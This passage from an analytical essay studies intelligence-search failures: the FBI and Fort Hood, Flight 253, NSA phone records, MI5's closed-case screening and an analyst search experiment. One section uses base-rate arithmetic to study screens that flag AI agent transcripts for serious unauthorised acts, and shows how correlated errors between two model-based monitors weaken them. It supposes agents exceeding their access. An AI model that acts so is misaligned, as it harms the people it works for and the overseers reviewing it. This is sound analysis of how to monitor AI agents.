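The FBI's engineers had built the message database in 2001 to record intercepted communications. Over the years it came to store large collections, which they had not designed it to do. The main screen looked like an email inbox. Until February 2009, the software had no tool for connecting a new message with earlier ones from the same sender, so a reader had to remember the name, keep notes outside the system, or think to run a search.

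The agent relied on his memory and notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of names and addresses but didn't add Hasan to it. The two men had referred Hasan to the FBI's Washington office in early January and no longer regarded him as part of the Awlaki case. Over the next five months they read 16 more messages between Hasan and Awlaki without connecting them to that referral.

A search could also have missed messages. The database offered a "full text" search and a "participant" search, which looked only at the accounts that had sent or received a message. Hasan's email address appeared in all 18 messages, but when the Webster Commission entered it as a full-text search, the system returned only nine. It missed messages from the website's contact form because the form had put the address between angle brackets, and the search could not handle the adjoining characters. The participant search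 returned all 18. A user who chose the full-text search would therefore have found only half the messages, despite entering the exact address, and would have seen no sign that any were missing.

Searching was also slow. The Commission's test queries took 20 seconds or longer, and some failed. One agent said the delays discouraged people from searching.

The San Diego agent searched once, on January 7, to see whether Awlaki had replied to the first message. He happened to use the participant search, which returned Hasan's January 1 message about Iran. He had read that message days earlier and marked it as not of interest. When he read it alongside the first message, which asked about martyrs, he changed his assessment and sent both to Washington.

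The same reader judged the same message differently once he had another to compare it with, which is good evidence that reading messages one at a time caused part of the loss. He had also just learned that the sender was probably an Army officer, which may also have changed his judgment.

This case falls between retrieval and recognition in the five stages of loss. The reader had each item and understood the words, but the items' importance lay in how they fitted together, and the system did not connect them for him. The Webster Commission described the work as a "linear, forward-looking workflow", in which readers judged each document as it arrived and had little occasion to go back.

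### The lead in Washington

The San Diego office took three weeks to identify the sender. The agent asked military investigators on his task force whether "Nidal Hasan" was in the armed forces. One of them searched the Defense Department's directories, found no match and reported on December 19 that Hasan wasn't in the military. On January 7 a colleague suggested there might be other information linking Hasan to the military. The investigator looked again and found Nidal Malik Hasan, an Army officer at the Walter Reed medical center in Washington.

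The investigator then misread "Comm Officer" in the personnel entry as communications officer, when it meant commissioned officer. The San Diego agent had been considering a report to the Defense Department and other agencies through the normal sharing channel, which was open to him. He dropped the idea because he feared that a communications officer might see the report and learn of the Awlaki investigation.

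Instead he sent a lead, the FBI's term for a request to another office to look into something. He marked it "routine" and "discretionary", as he had earlier leads from the Awlaki case. Under the FBI's rules, the Washington office could decide what to do about it and had no written deadline.

A supervisor in Washington read the lead nearly 50 days later, on February 25. His office had been busy with threats around President Obama's inauguration. He assigned it to a task force officer from the Defense Department's criminal investigative service, who read it on May 27, the ninetieth day and his deadline under an informal rule. The officer completed the assessment in four hours.

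The officer confirmed Hasan's post and security clearance. He searched a telephone database for links to suspects and the FBI's case files for Hasan's email address, but found only the lead itself. He also obtained about 65 pages of Army personnel records, which showed that superiors had praised Hasan's research on Islam and military service and that the Army had promoted him to major ten days earlier. The officer had no access to local Army files, which showed that Hasan's program directors had ranked him in the bottom 25 percent and put him on probation. The officer concluded that Hasan had written to Awlaki for his research.

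The officer never searched the database that held the messages, because he didn't know it existed. *Lessons from Fort Hood*, by the Commission's deputy chair, Douglas Winter (2012), reports that a search that day would have returned 12 more messages from Hasan and both of Awlaki's replies. In his written response, the officer described Hasan's messages as "to date, unanswered" and stated that his office had reviewed FBI databases. His supervisor had asked whether he had checked all of them, and he had said yes.

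The two men decided not to interview Hasan because they thought an interview would reveal that the FBI was reading Awlaki's messages, and could damage the career of an officer who seemed to be doing legitimate research. The first reason did not persuade the Webster Commission, since FBI agents regularly interview people under a pretext. An agent could, for example, have asked Hasan for his views on radicalization.

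On June 11 the San Diego agent read the response and thought it "slim". He knew the Washington supervisor but didn't want to be "the heavy", so he asked the military investigator on his own task force to query it. The investigator emailed the Washington officer and pointed out that nobody had interviewed Hasan or contacted his command. He suspected that Hasan might be an informant, so he also asked whether Hasan was "a friend of WFO", the Washington field office. The Washington officer replied that Hasan was not, and offered to reassess the case if San Diego had more information.

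San Diego did have more messages, in a database that the agent and the analyst used every day, but neither looked. They took the response to mean that Washington had searched the database, and they probably believed that they would have noticed any further messages. The San Diego investigator remembered a final phone call in which the Washington officer told him that the Washington office didn't interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites, but the Washington officer did not recall the call. San Diego then dropped the matter around June 15, and Hasan sent his last message the next day.

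The Webster Commission found that each office thought the other was responsible for Hasan. In FBI practice, the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but no written policy established this, and none required the two offices to take their disagreement to headquarters. The search for Mihdhar and Hazmi had suffered from a similar gap. In 2009, though, the people involved were exchanging emails about Hasan himself almost five months before he attacked.

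### Flight 253

Information about Abdulmutallab was spread across several agencies. On November 18, 2009, his father met officials at the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria. He feared that his son had come under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen. Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen, was by then a major concern. NPR's *Despite Information, Suspect Slipped Through Cracks* (2010) reported that the NSA had intercepted conversations in which the group's leaders discussed a Nigerian apparently in training for an attack.

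The White House (2010) review, a six-page summary published within weeks, adds that agencies also had information about the group's plans and about an unidentified associate whom they later believed to be Abdulmutallab. Most of these fragments arrived between mid-October and late December. The father's report named his son but did not describe a plot, and as far as is publicly known, the intercepts that pointed to a plot did not include a full name.

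The embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided the evidence was too weak. They entered him only in a general database of known and suspected terrorists, which did not stop anyone from boarding a plane. The evidence they needed was in other databases, and the White House found that the staff responsible for watchlisting had not searched all of them.

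Abdulmutallab also held a valid US visa, but the State Department at first believed he had none because someone had misspelled his name. This was the same kind of retrieval failure as in the invented search for the *Halvard*. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) notes that the consular officer could have used a "fuzzy" search, which also finds similar spellings, or searched by passport number. Either would probably have found the visa.

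The committee identified 14 points of failure. Sorted by stage of loss, they look like this. (The sorting is approximate and isn't the committee's own.)

| Stage of loss | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| Collection | The NSA did not pursue opportunities to collect more |
| Retrieval | A CIA regional division did not search the relevant databases; the CIA's Counterterrorism Center ran only a limited name search; the NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research |
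| Recognition | CIA analysts did not connect the reports; NCTC analysts did not connect them; analysts did not connect reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab; analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen |
| Passing on | Some CIA offices did not receive reports; the CIA held back a key report until after the attack; an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports; the NSA did not nominate him for a watchlist |
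| Action | The State Department did not revoke his visa; no agency put him on a watchlist |

Some of these failures were mundane. The FBI analyst, for instance, couldn't open the reports because someone had set up her computer profile incorrectly. The committee thought she might otherwise have identified the threat.

### Whether sharing had failed again

The White House and the Senate committee disagreed about what had gone wrong. John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, told reporters that it "was not a failure to share information". The White House review found that all the information had been available to the analysts at the CIA and the NCTC whose job was to combine intelligence from every source. According to the review, barriers between agencies had "now, 8 years later, largely been overcome", and the analysts had failed to connect fragments they could see.

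The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected this distinction and held that some of the systemic problems of 2001 remained, according to CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11*. Its chairman, Dianne Feinstein, and vice chairman, Kit Bond, had already complained in a joint statement after a closed hearing that CIA material and intercepted communications "never reached the proper places".

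The White House and the committee were both largely right, because they were talking about different people. The White House's claim covers the watchlisting staff and the CIA and NCTC analysts with access to all sources. The committee also considered everyone else who might have noticed something, such as officers in other agencies who followed Yemen. It thought these officers might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out its report in time. The White House review itself lists a delayed report among the human errors, so its statement that sharing did not appear to have contributed is too strong.

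Still, the people with the broadest access also missed the plot. The White House noted that the CIA and the NCTC were deliberately given overlapping duties so that one could catch what the other missed, but in December 2009 both were concentrating on attacks the group was planning inside Yemen. A second team is much less useful if it has the same priorities as the first. The NCTC was also short of staff, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that nobody there was assigned to track all of the group's threats to the United States itself.

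By the time of the Fort Hood case, the reforms had removed some of the obstacles to sharing information that existed in 2001. In June 2001, the FBI's New York agents asked about the men in the Kuala Lumpur photographs and got no answer. In 2009, the FBI's San Diego office sent its Washington office the full text of Hasan's first two messages without being asked. A military investigator inside the Washington office could get Army records from a colleague the day he needed them.

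Other barriers remained. The FBI had given the investigator a desk on the task force, but no access to the message database and no training on it. The Army's damaging files stayed with Hasan's local command. At the Defense Department, only the investigators assigned to the two task forces knew about his messages. Better sharing might well have changed the result here, since the Washington supervisor later said that his office would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all of the messages. (He said this after the shooting, which makes it weaker evidence.)

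In San Diego, the agent and the analyst failed to connect the 18 messages because they had no easy way to call up a sender's earlier messages and nothing prompted them to try. A lack of sharing can't explain the failure. They had all the messages in one database, with full access and good reason to care, and no rule prevented them from looking and no other agency was withholding anything.

This is a serious problem for the view that agencies fail because they don't share information. Sharing gives each reader access to more items, but someone still has to put the right ones together, which gets harder as the number of items grows.

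### What the search systems could not do

Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, asked a panel under John McLaughlin, a former acting head of the CIA, to review both cases together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* quotes the panel's April 2010 report, which the government later released with redactions. The panel found inadequate information technology in both cases. The systems didn't help analysts find relevant reports "in a sea of fragmentary data" or correct for small human errors.

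NCTC analysts had access to more than 28 separate databases, most with their own log-on. An analyst had to search each one and then look for connections between the results by hand. So the government had given analysts access to the data but no practical way to search it all at once.

The panel described the search tools as "intolerant of even simple mistakes". The tools also couldn't answer a question such as which people with a passport or visa valid for entry to the United States or Britain might be affiliated with the Yemeni group. An analyst could look up a name, but the intercepts about a Nigerian in training didn't include one. To use the intercepts, the analyst needed to search by description and get back a list of names. Abdulmutallab might well have been on such a list after his father's visit, if somebody had found his visa.

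Besides software, the panel blamed human error, inefficient processes, unclear responsibilities and "an occasional lack of individual inquisitiveness". It also found that officials disagreed about what the law allowed them to do with information on Americans, and that existing policy limited how far agencies could combine their data. That mattered more for Hasan, an American citizen, than for Abdulmutallab. A system that automatically linked everyone's messages would have made Hasan easier to find, but it would also have linked the messages of the many people who had asked Awlaki about religion and done nothing wrong.

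There is strong evidence that the tools contributed, because the Webster Commission reproduced the failed search and the visa check failed because of a misspelling. It is less certain how much difference better tools would have made. The participant search worked and the San Diego agent knew how to use it, but in June 2009 he had no reason to run it, or at least didn't think he did.

### How the warnings looked at the time

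Awlaki had a milder reputation in early 2009 than he did later. He answered ordinary questions from Western Muslims about matters such as divorce and fasting during Ramadan. The FBI knew of no case in which he had directly told someone who contacted him through the website to commit violence. The San Diego readers suspected him of larger ambitions, but the Washington office saw him as merely inspirational.

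Hasan wrote under his own name, and when he offered Awlaki financial help, he added that everything should be legal. The Webster Commission accepted that someone who had seen only the first two messages and the Army personnel file might reasonably have taken him for a researcher.

The database also had no way to rank messages by how worrying they were, so a question about martyrdom arrived in the same queue as one about fasting. The Commission cites studies in which trained reviewers of lawsuit documents agreed only 70 to 76 percent of the time about which ones were relevant. The San Diego analyst and agent also disagreed about Hasan twice, once over the essay prize and once over the message on suicide bombing. The analyst wanted another look at the suicide bombing message. The agent dismissed it because he thought Hasan was reporting someone else's opinion, although Hasan had written that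 the logic "seems to make sense to me".

For these reasons the Commission concluded that the two men worked in unreasonable circumstances but did not act unreasonably as reviewers. It declined to judge their individual labels without the context of the nearly 20,000 other documents they had read by June 2009. This is a sensible reply to hindsight bias, but the FBI redacted the figure that would help most, the number of leads that the Awlaki investigation produced. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many other correspondents looked as worrying as Hasan and turned out to be harmless.

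Officials made a similar defence in the Flight 253 case. They told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The White House agreed that no one could have predicted the attack from the father's warning alone.

These defences work well for the single items, but less well for what people did after they noticed something. The San Diego analyst picked out Hasan's first message. The agent called the Washington assessment inadequate in June, five months before the shooting, and emails from that week confirm it. The embassy in Abuja recommended the No Fly List before anyone knew what Abdulmutallab would do. In each case somebody had judged the man worth a closer look, and a search for more information would have taken very little effort. In San Diego, one search by participant would have brought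 up all of Hasan's messages.

Finding them might not have saved anyone. The Webster Commission read all 184 surviving emails that Hasan had sent or received on his private account in the two weeks before the shooting, and found no sign of the attack. In one he told his brother how to divide his property if he died, which is a normal thing for a soldier to do before leaving for Afghanistan. A preliminary investigation in June might have led to an interview and a call to his commanders, and so to the bad reports in his local files. It might also have ended with a warning and no further action. The case against the agencies that handled Abdulmutallab is stronger, because a No Fly listing would have kept him off the plane.

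### What the FBI changed

The Webster Commission considered whether each of the FBI's later reforms would have made a difference. The FBI abolished discretionary leads, but the staff involved agreed with the Commission that they would have acted the same way without such leads. Engineers added automatic links between related emails, but these would have missed Hasan's first seven messages because he sent them through the website's form. A reader who had forgotten Hasan's name also might not have clicked on the link.

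A plain checklist looked more promising. If a suspect might have written to the subject of another investigation, the checklist required whoever was assessing the suspect to compare the suspect's email accounts against four named databases, including the one that held Hasan's messages. The Commission thought it could have significantly affected the Washington assessment. The FBI sent the checklist to its field offices on September 24, 2009, six weeks before the shooting, but it did not take effect until November 15.

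The FBI also began to use software that ranked documents by likely importance for a human reader. This was a more modest aim than automatically ranking suspects, which other agencies have tried. In a separate pilot project, engineers tested a tool on the Awlaki collection and found it 96 to 98 percent accurate, but the FBI redacted what the tool was supposed to identify, so the figure is hard to interpret. When the Commission finished its report, the pilot was on hold because the engineers had more pressing work.

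## Automated screening: NSA phone records and MI5's closed cases

The FBI's two readers in San Diego opened every message themselves, but an agency can also have software search a whole collection first and give its staff a short list. The NSA searched telephone records this way for contacts of terrorism suspects, but its lists contributed little to any known case. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used the same approach to screen people it had stopped investigating. Its list included Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017, nine days before the scheduled meeting to discuss the list.

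### From one number to 420,000

The Guardian revealed the phone programme in June 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The fullest public account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Members of the Board, an independent US government agency, read classified files and watched the NSA demonstrate the system.

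Under secret court orders, some American telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record showed the phone numbers involved, the time of the call and its length, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

Analysts could search the phone records only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find specific facts that gave reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the number and a terrorist organisation. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

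The lists grew quickly with each hop. The Oversight Board gave the example of a seed with 75 contacts, each of whom has 75 new contacts, and so on. The first hop contains 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000. Someone at the third hop might have a plumber whose sister once phoned the suspect.

In 2012 the court also let the NSA run searches on all approved seeds automatically and pool the results in a "corporate store". The NSA used about 300 seeds that year. The Board estimated that a store built from that many would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. The estimate assumes that the lists don't overlap, so the true figure was probably lower. Analysts could search the store for any number for a valid intelligence purpose, whether or not they suspected its owner of anything.

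Very little of this reached other agencies. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent out 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. After the software found connections, NSA staff still had to decide which ones mattered.

### Twelve success stories

After the leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism events in which two of their surveillance programmes had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records. The Oversight Board examined all twelve and sorted them by how the records were used, placing some cases in more than one category.

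| Use of the phone records | Cases | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 | Helped investigators direct their effort |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 | Nearly always matched what the FBI had found independently |
| Ranking leads in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
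| Discovering that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. In early September, the NSA was monitoring the email of an al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask him about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned he was being watched and gave up the plan. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his connection to the plot, and it did not arrest him until the following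 January, so getting the number quickly made no visible difference.

The strongest evidence for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number was indirectly connected to a Somali number it was tracking because of a link to the terrorist group al Shabaab. The FBI found that the San Diego number belonged to Moalin, whom it had investigated several years earlier, closing the case for lack of information. Agents reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to al Shabaab. The Oversight Board noted that Moalin's number already linked several open FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it without the programme. It also doubted that the NSA needed everyone's records to find the contacts of a single Somali number.

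These findings are fairly strong evidence against the programme, because the agencies chose the cases and had every reason to include their best examples. The Board's judgments about what would have happened without the phone records are less certain, especially in Moalin's case, where the Board conceded that conventional methods might have taken longer or missed the connection.

In the Zazi case, the first clue came from watching a known target abroad. Investigators discovered an early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange in the same way, after the NSA noticed that an extremist in Yemen was in contact with someone in Kansas City. The Board reviewed the collection of messages from foreign targets separately, later in 2014, and viewed it more favourably. A message to an al Qaeda courier about explosives is much better evidence than a phone number's presence on a list of 420,000.

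### The officials' defence

Officials gave three reasons for holding all the records in advance. An analyst could see a suspect's contacts almost at once, while a legal request to each phone company might take days. The NSA's records went back five years, but the companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. The second and third hops could also reveal links that nobody would have thought to look for. Suppose suspect A phones an unknown person, B, and nothing about the calls looks odd. An investigator would have no reason to request B's records, even though they might show that B also phones C, another suspect.

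The Oversight Board accepted that these capabilities were real. It also acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can be valuable without ever supplying the one fact that stops an attack. But it couldn't find a case in which the speed, the longer history or the extra hops had produced a result that was otherwise out of reach. The programme also had a serious cost to privacy, since the government was storing a record of almost everyone's calls. (The Board concluded that the law didn't authorise it either.)

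Some officials replied that the programme was like fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The Board pointed out that there had already been three terrorist plots: the subway plot, the attempt to bomb Flight 253, and a failed car bombing in Times Square. The programme gave no advance notice of any of them. Flight 253 is the weakest example, because Abdulmutallab prepared his attack abroad, and American call records would have helped only if he had been in contact with someone in the United States.

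They also argued that the programme could have exposed the September 11 hijacker Mihdhar. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between him and an al Qaeda safe house in Yemen, but didn't know he was phoning from San Diego. The Oversight Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. It added that the CIA already knew about Mihdhar's visa.

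The Board was right that nobody needed the whole country's records to find this one caller. But its alternative required someone to make a request, and nobody had even asked the NSA to search its own database for Hazmi's surname. A system that automatically ran every approved seed would have removed the need for a request. This is probably the officials' best argument, though it supports automatic searching more than it supports collecting everyone's records. Someone would still have had to read the result and pass it on, which the agencies had failed to do with much of what they already knew about Mihdhar.

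### Doubts inside the NSA

Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014, defended bulk collection by saying, "You need the haystack to find the needle." Some of his staff were less sure. In 2015 The Intercept published about a dozen documents from Snowden's files in which NSA employees discussed data overload. Many came from columns that analysts wrote for the agency's internal network.

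In the 2012 column "Do We Need a Bigger SIGINT Truck?" (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications), an analyst told a story about two people who buy melons for a dollar each and sell them for the same price. When they notice they aren't making a profit, one suggests getting a bigger truck. The analyst had spent a day trying to find out which sources of phone data were most important, in case the agency ran out of storage and had to shut something off, but there were no measurements to settle the question. A running joke was that the only way to learn whether a source mattered was to switch it off and see if anyone screamed.

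Another analyst warned in 2011 that the agency risked "analysis paralysis", because its staff struggled to choose the best of endless possibilities. A column called "Cognitive Overflow?" expressed doubt that better computers would solve the problem, because more computing power, it said, had often increased the demands on analysts' attention. The intelligence agencies' 2013 budget included $48.6 million for projects on "Coping with Information Overload".

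These documents show that some people close to the work thought volume was a problem, but they are weak evidence of how much it harmed results. Most are opinion pieces, and The Intercept acknowledged that some of the writers thought the agency was adjusting well. None specifically mentioned the Patriot Act, the law under which the NSA collected the phone records, so the complaints concern the agency's work in general. But the analyst who couldn't find any measurements had identified a gap that the Oversight Board later tried to fill for one programme.

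### The base-rate problem in numbers

The Intercept also published a slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, that illustrated the difficulty with a simple example. An analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but an analyst with 300 leads, ten of them interesting, probably can't make much use of them. The longer list has ten times as many interesting leads, but its precision is about 3 percent, compared with 33 percent for the shorter one.

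Serious misconduct by AI agents may be much rarer than good leads are on that list. Suppose that a company has the transcripts of one million agent runs, and that in 100 of them the agent committed a serious unauthorised act. The company screens them all with software that catches 95 percent of the serious runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. (All of these figures are assumptions, including the accuracy of the screen.)

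The screen flags 95 of the 100 serious runs and 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Its precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9 percent. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. On average, the reviewer would spend more than two working days reading about 105 false flags for each real one. After enough days of this, a tired reviewer may dismiss a real flag too.

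The screen still greatly reduces the amount of reading. Reading all million transcripts at the same speed would take about 167,000 hours, while a company could hire 21 people and finish the flagged runs in two weeks. Low precision makes a screen expensive, and whether it is worth using depends on how damaging a missed run would be.

A larger collection can make matters worse. Suppose the company adds another million runs of a much safer kind, of which only five are serious. The screen catches about five more serious runs and produces about 10,000 more false flags. Reviewers spend about 18 hours for each serious run caught in the first million, and about 350 hours for each one caught in the second. This repeats the melon sellers' mistake, although Alexander could fairly have answered that nobody would have found those five runs without the larger collection.

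One remedy is to run a second screen on the flagged runs and review only those that both screens flag. If the second screen is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps about 90 of the 95 serious runs and 1 percent of the false flags, or about 100. Precision rises to about 47 percent, and the review takes 32 hours.

A second independent flag helps so much because each flag multiplies the odds that a run is serious by 95. The screen flags 95 percent of serious runs and 1 percent of harmless ones, so a flag is 95 times as likely on a serious run. Before screening, the odds are 1 to 9,999. One flag raises them to about 1 to 105, and a second raises them to about 0.9 to 1.

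But two screens are often wrong about the same runs. If Maria's team in the invented billing transcript had agreed to share her login, the agent's use of it would be harmless, but two screens reading the transcript with no record of the agreement would probably both flag it. This could easily happen with two language models trained on similar material and given similar instructions.

Suppose that the second screen catches 95 percent of the serious runs that reach it but also repeats half of the first screen's false flags. A second flag then multiplies the odds that a run is serious by only 1.9 (95/50). The following figures, which assume the same 95 percent catch rate, show that even a small overlap in false flags makes a second flag much weaker evidence.

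| Screening | Serious runs caught | False flags | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
| Two, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% | 32 |
| Two; the second repeats a tenth of the false flags | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 |
| Two; the second repeats half of the false flags | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 848 |

Testing the two screens separately would not reveal this, because in every row the second screen could have a false flag rate of exactly 1 percent across the whole million runs. To find the overlap, the company would have to run both screens on the same harmless runs and count how often both flag the same one.

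A company could instead review every run that either screen flags, so that it misses fewer serious ones, but shared errors limit this strategy too. Two independent screens would together miss only about one serious run in 400, but if both miss the same five runs, the second catches nothing new. In either strategy, a second screen helps most when it uses different information from the first. For example, checking each login against the company's list of access rights would clear Maria's agent using information that isn't in the transcript.

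Searching where the base rate is higher also improves precision. If one run in 1,000 were serious instead of one in 10,000, the single screen would have a precision of almost 9 percent with no change to the software. The NSA did something similar by starting from known suspects, but it had lost much of the advantage by the third hop.

### MI5's closed cases

MI5 searched a group in which the base rate was presumably much higher than among phone users in general. It calls a person it investigates a subject of interest. That person may become dangerous after the case is closed, so MI5 needs a way to decide whom to look at again.

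Abedi was one of these closed subjects. In 2015 MI5 opened and closed a case on him on the same day, according to Professional Security's *Arena inquiry volume three*. In January 2017 a man imprisoned for terrorism offences phoned Abedi, who also visited him in prison. The public inquiry later described this prisoner as a significant radicalising influence on Abedi. Between December 2013 and January 2017, Abedi was in direct contact with three other subjects of interest. The Jersey Evening Post's *Final report from public inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing to be published* (2023) reported that one had links to al Qaeda, another to Libyan extremists, and MI5 suspected the third of planning to travel to Syria.

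In March 2017 Abedi's name hit a "priority indicator" in Operation CLEMATIS, MI5's process for closed subjects. The Jersey Evening Post described the process as a "data-washing exercise" that placed him among a small number of former subjects who merited further consideration. MI5 scheduled a meeting for May 31 to consider the results. He attacked on May 22, at least seven weeks after the hit.

The exercise produced a short list that included one future attacker, which is a much better result than any the Oversight Board found in the NSA's twelve cases. But to judge the exercise properly, we would also need to know how many of the others on the list posed no danger and how many dangerous people it left out.

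An earlier meeting might not have stopped him. According to Professional Security, its purpose was to decide whether to refer him for further "low-level investigative enquiries". Those enquiries would have taken time and might have found nothing.

MI5 had other information that such enquiries might have used. In the months before the attack, it received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi, judged that they concerned possible crime unrelated to terrorism, and didn't pass them to the police. A later review found that, in retrospect, they could be seen as highly relevant to the attack. Hindsight may explain some of the difference between the two readings. But an officer who read the intelligence alongside the March result might have understood it differently in April, much as the San Diego agent changed his mind about Hasan's message on Iran after rereading it next to an earlier one.

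David Anderson, a senior lawyer, assessed the internal reviews by MI5 and the police in *Attacks in London and Manchester, March-June 2017* (2017). He thought the Manchester attack could conceivably have been averted "had the cards fallen differently", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack 'could have been stopped'*. But he considered it "unknowable" whether reopening the investigation would have averted it, and MI5 assessed that it would not have.

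Sir John Saunders, who chaired the later public inquiry, thought internal reviews were not enough in this case, even with Anderson's check. He wrote in the Manchester Arena Inquiry report that Anderson had not seen or heard everything Saunders had. Saunders found a "significant missed opportunity" to take action that might have prevented the attack, but according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (2023), he could not conclude, even on the balance of probabilities, whether it would have. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2023) linked the missed opportunity to a delay in sharing intelligence inside MI5 and a lack of context when officers did share it. This was a separate problem from the late meeting. Saunders heard much of the evidence in closed hearings, as ProtectUK's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Three report published* (2023) notes, so outsiders can't fully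 check his reasoning.

The re-check software had found Abedi's name, and MI5 had judged the results worth a meeting, but nobody had yet decided what to do about him. Better software would not have helped, but an earlier meeting would at least have given MI5 a chance to act. The NSA had the opposite problem, since it could get phone numbers to the FBI quickly, but the FBI had usually found them already.

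## How analysts search a large file, and what software has changed

MI5's software had a fixed list of closed cases to check. Most intelligence questions are more open. An analyst has a search box and a few hours to find out what happened and why. Inquiries are a poor guide to how well analysts usually search, because they study searches that ended badly and seldom establish everything the files contained. Researchers who build the file themselves know what is in it, so they can see what a searcher missed.

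### The Ariane 501 experiment

Patterson and colleagues built their file around a rocket accident. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, exploded less than a minute after lift-off, destroying the four Cluster scientific satellites it carried. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. On the faster rocket, a velocity figure grew too large for the software to handle. The main and backup guidance units shut down together, and the rocket treated their diagnostic data as steering commands.

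The researchers and a professional searcher from an intelligence agency gathered about 2,000 documents, mostly press and trade reports. About 60 percent discussed the accident, and 35 percent gave background, such as other launch failures. The remaining 5 percent were irrelevant, including articles about women named Ariane. The researchers judged nine documents "high-profit", meaning both on topic and unusually informative.

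Ten professional analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience took part in sessions of three to four hours. None had been following the rocket. They could search by keyword, browse titles and dates, and paste passages into a text editor. Each had to give a short spoken briefing on when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were. The analysts thought aloud as they worked while two researchers watched and recorded them.

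The results cover only eight of the ten analysts because one investigated the wrong satellite failure and another wouldn't finish. The printer was broken, and he relied on comparing documents side by side on paper.

Relevant documents were easy to find in this file because more than half were about the accident, whereas real warnings can be far rarer. Also, nobody was trying to deceive the analysts. The experiment therefore tests whether experienced people can pick the best sources from a large pile of mostly relevant ones and notice when those sources disagree. It provides little evidence about how well they would find rare documents.

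### From 725 documents to three

Participant 5, who had 17 years of experience, first searched for the European Space Agency by its name or initials. The search returned 725 documents. He looked at three articles to find the date of the accident, then limited the search to documents published after June 1, 1996, which left 419. He did no more keyword searches.

From the list of titles and dates, he opened 28 documents, of which 24 were relevant. He copied passages from eight and based his briefing mainly on three, one of which he called "a definite keeper". (The paper is inconsistent about how well he chose. According to the text, he opened six of the nine best documents and all three of his main sources were among them. According to the tables, he opened two and relied on one.)

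The other seven worked similarly. When a search returned too many documents, they added conditions until the list looked manageable, then kept to that list. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), a longer account of the experiment, reports that none of the eight ever broadened a search. Some said aloud that they ought to run another search but didn't. They had a reason not to, since each new query erased the software's record of which documents they had opened and marked.

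The following figures come from the published tables. "Best documents" are the nine that the researchers rated highest.

| Participant | Relied on any of the best? | Documents in final search | Best documents among them | Documents opened | Best documents opened | Minutes | Inaccurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 161 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 169 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 68 | 0 |
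| 5 | Yes | 419 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 96 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 66 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 73 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| 6 | No | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| 8 | No | 194 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Only participants 3 and 9 ran searches that missed most of the nine best documents. The other six participants each had six to eight of the nine in their results, but together they opened only a third of these (14 of 42). Participant 8 had eight of the nine in the results and opened none of them.

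The titles and dates in the list gave the analysts little help in choosing what to read. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the best documents, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings", published four days earlier, was a one-paragraph abstract.

Participant 7 ran the most efficient search. He already knew roughly what had caused the accident, so he searched for "software" and "guidance" and got 66 documents, including seven of the best. Someone with no idea of the cause could not have chosen those words. The September 11 investigators had the same advantage when they searched for Mihdhar by name.

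### Why some briefings were more accurate

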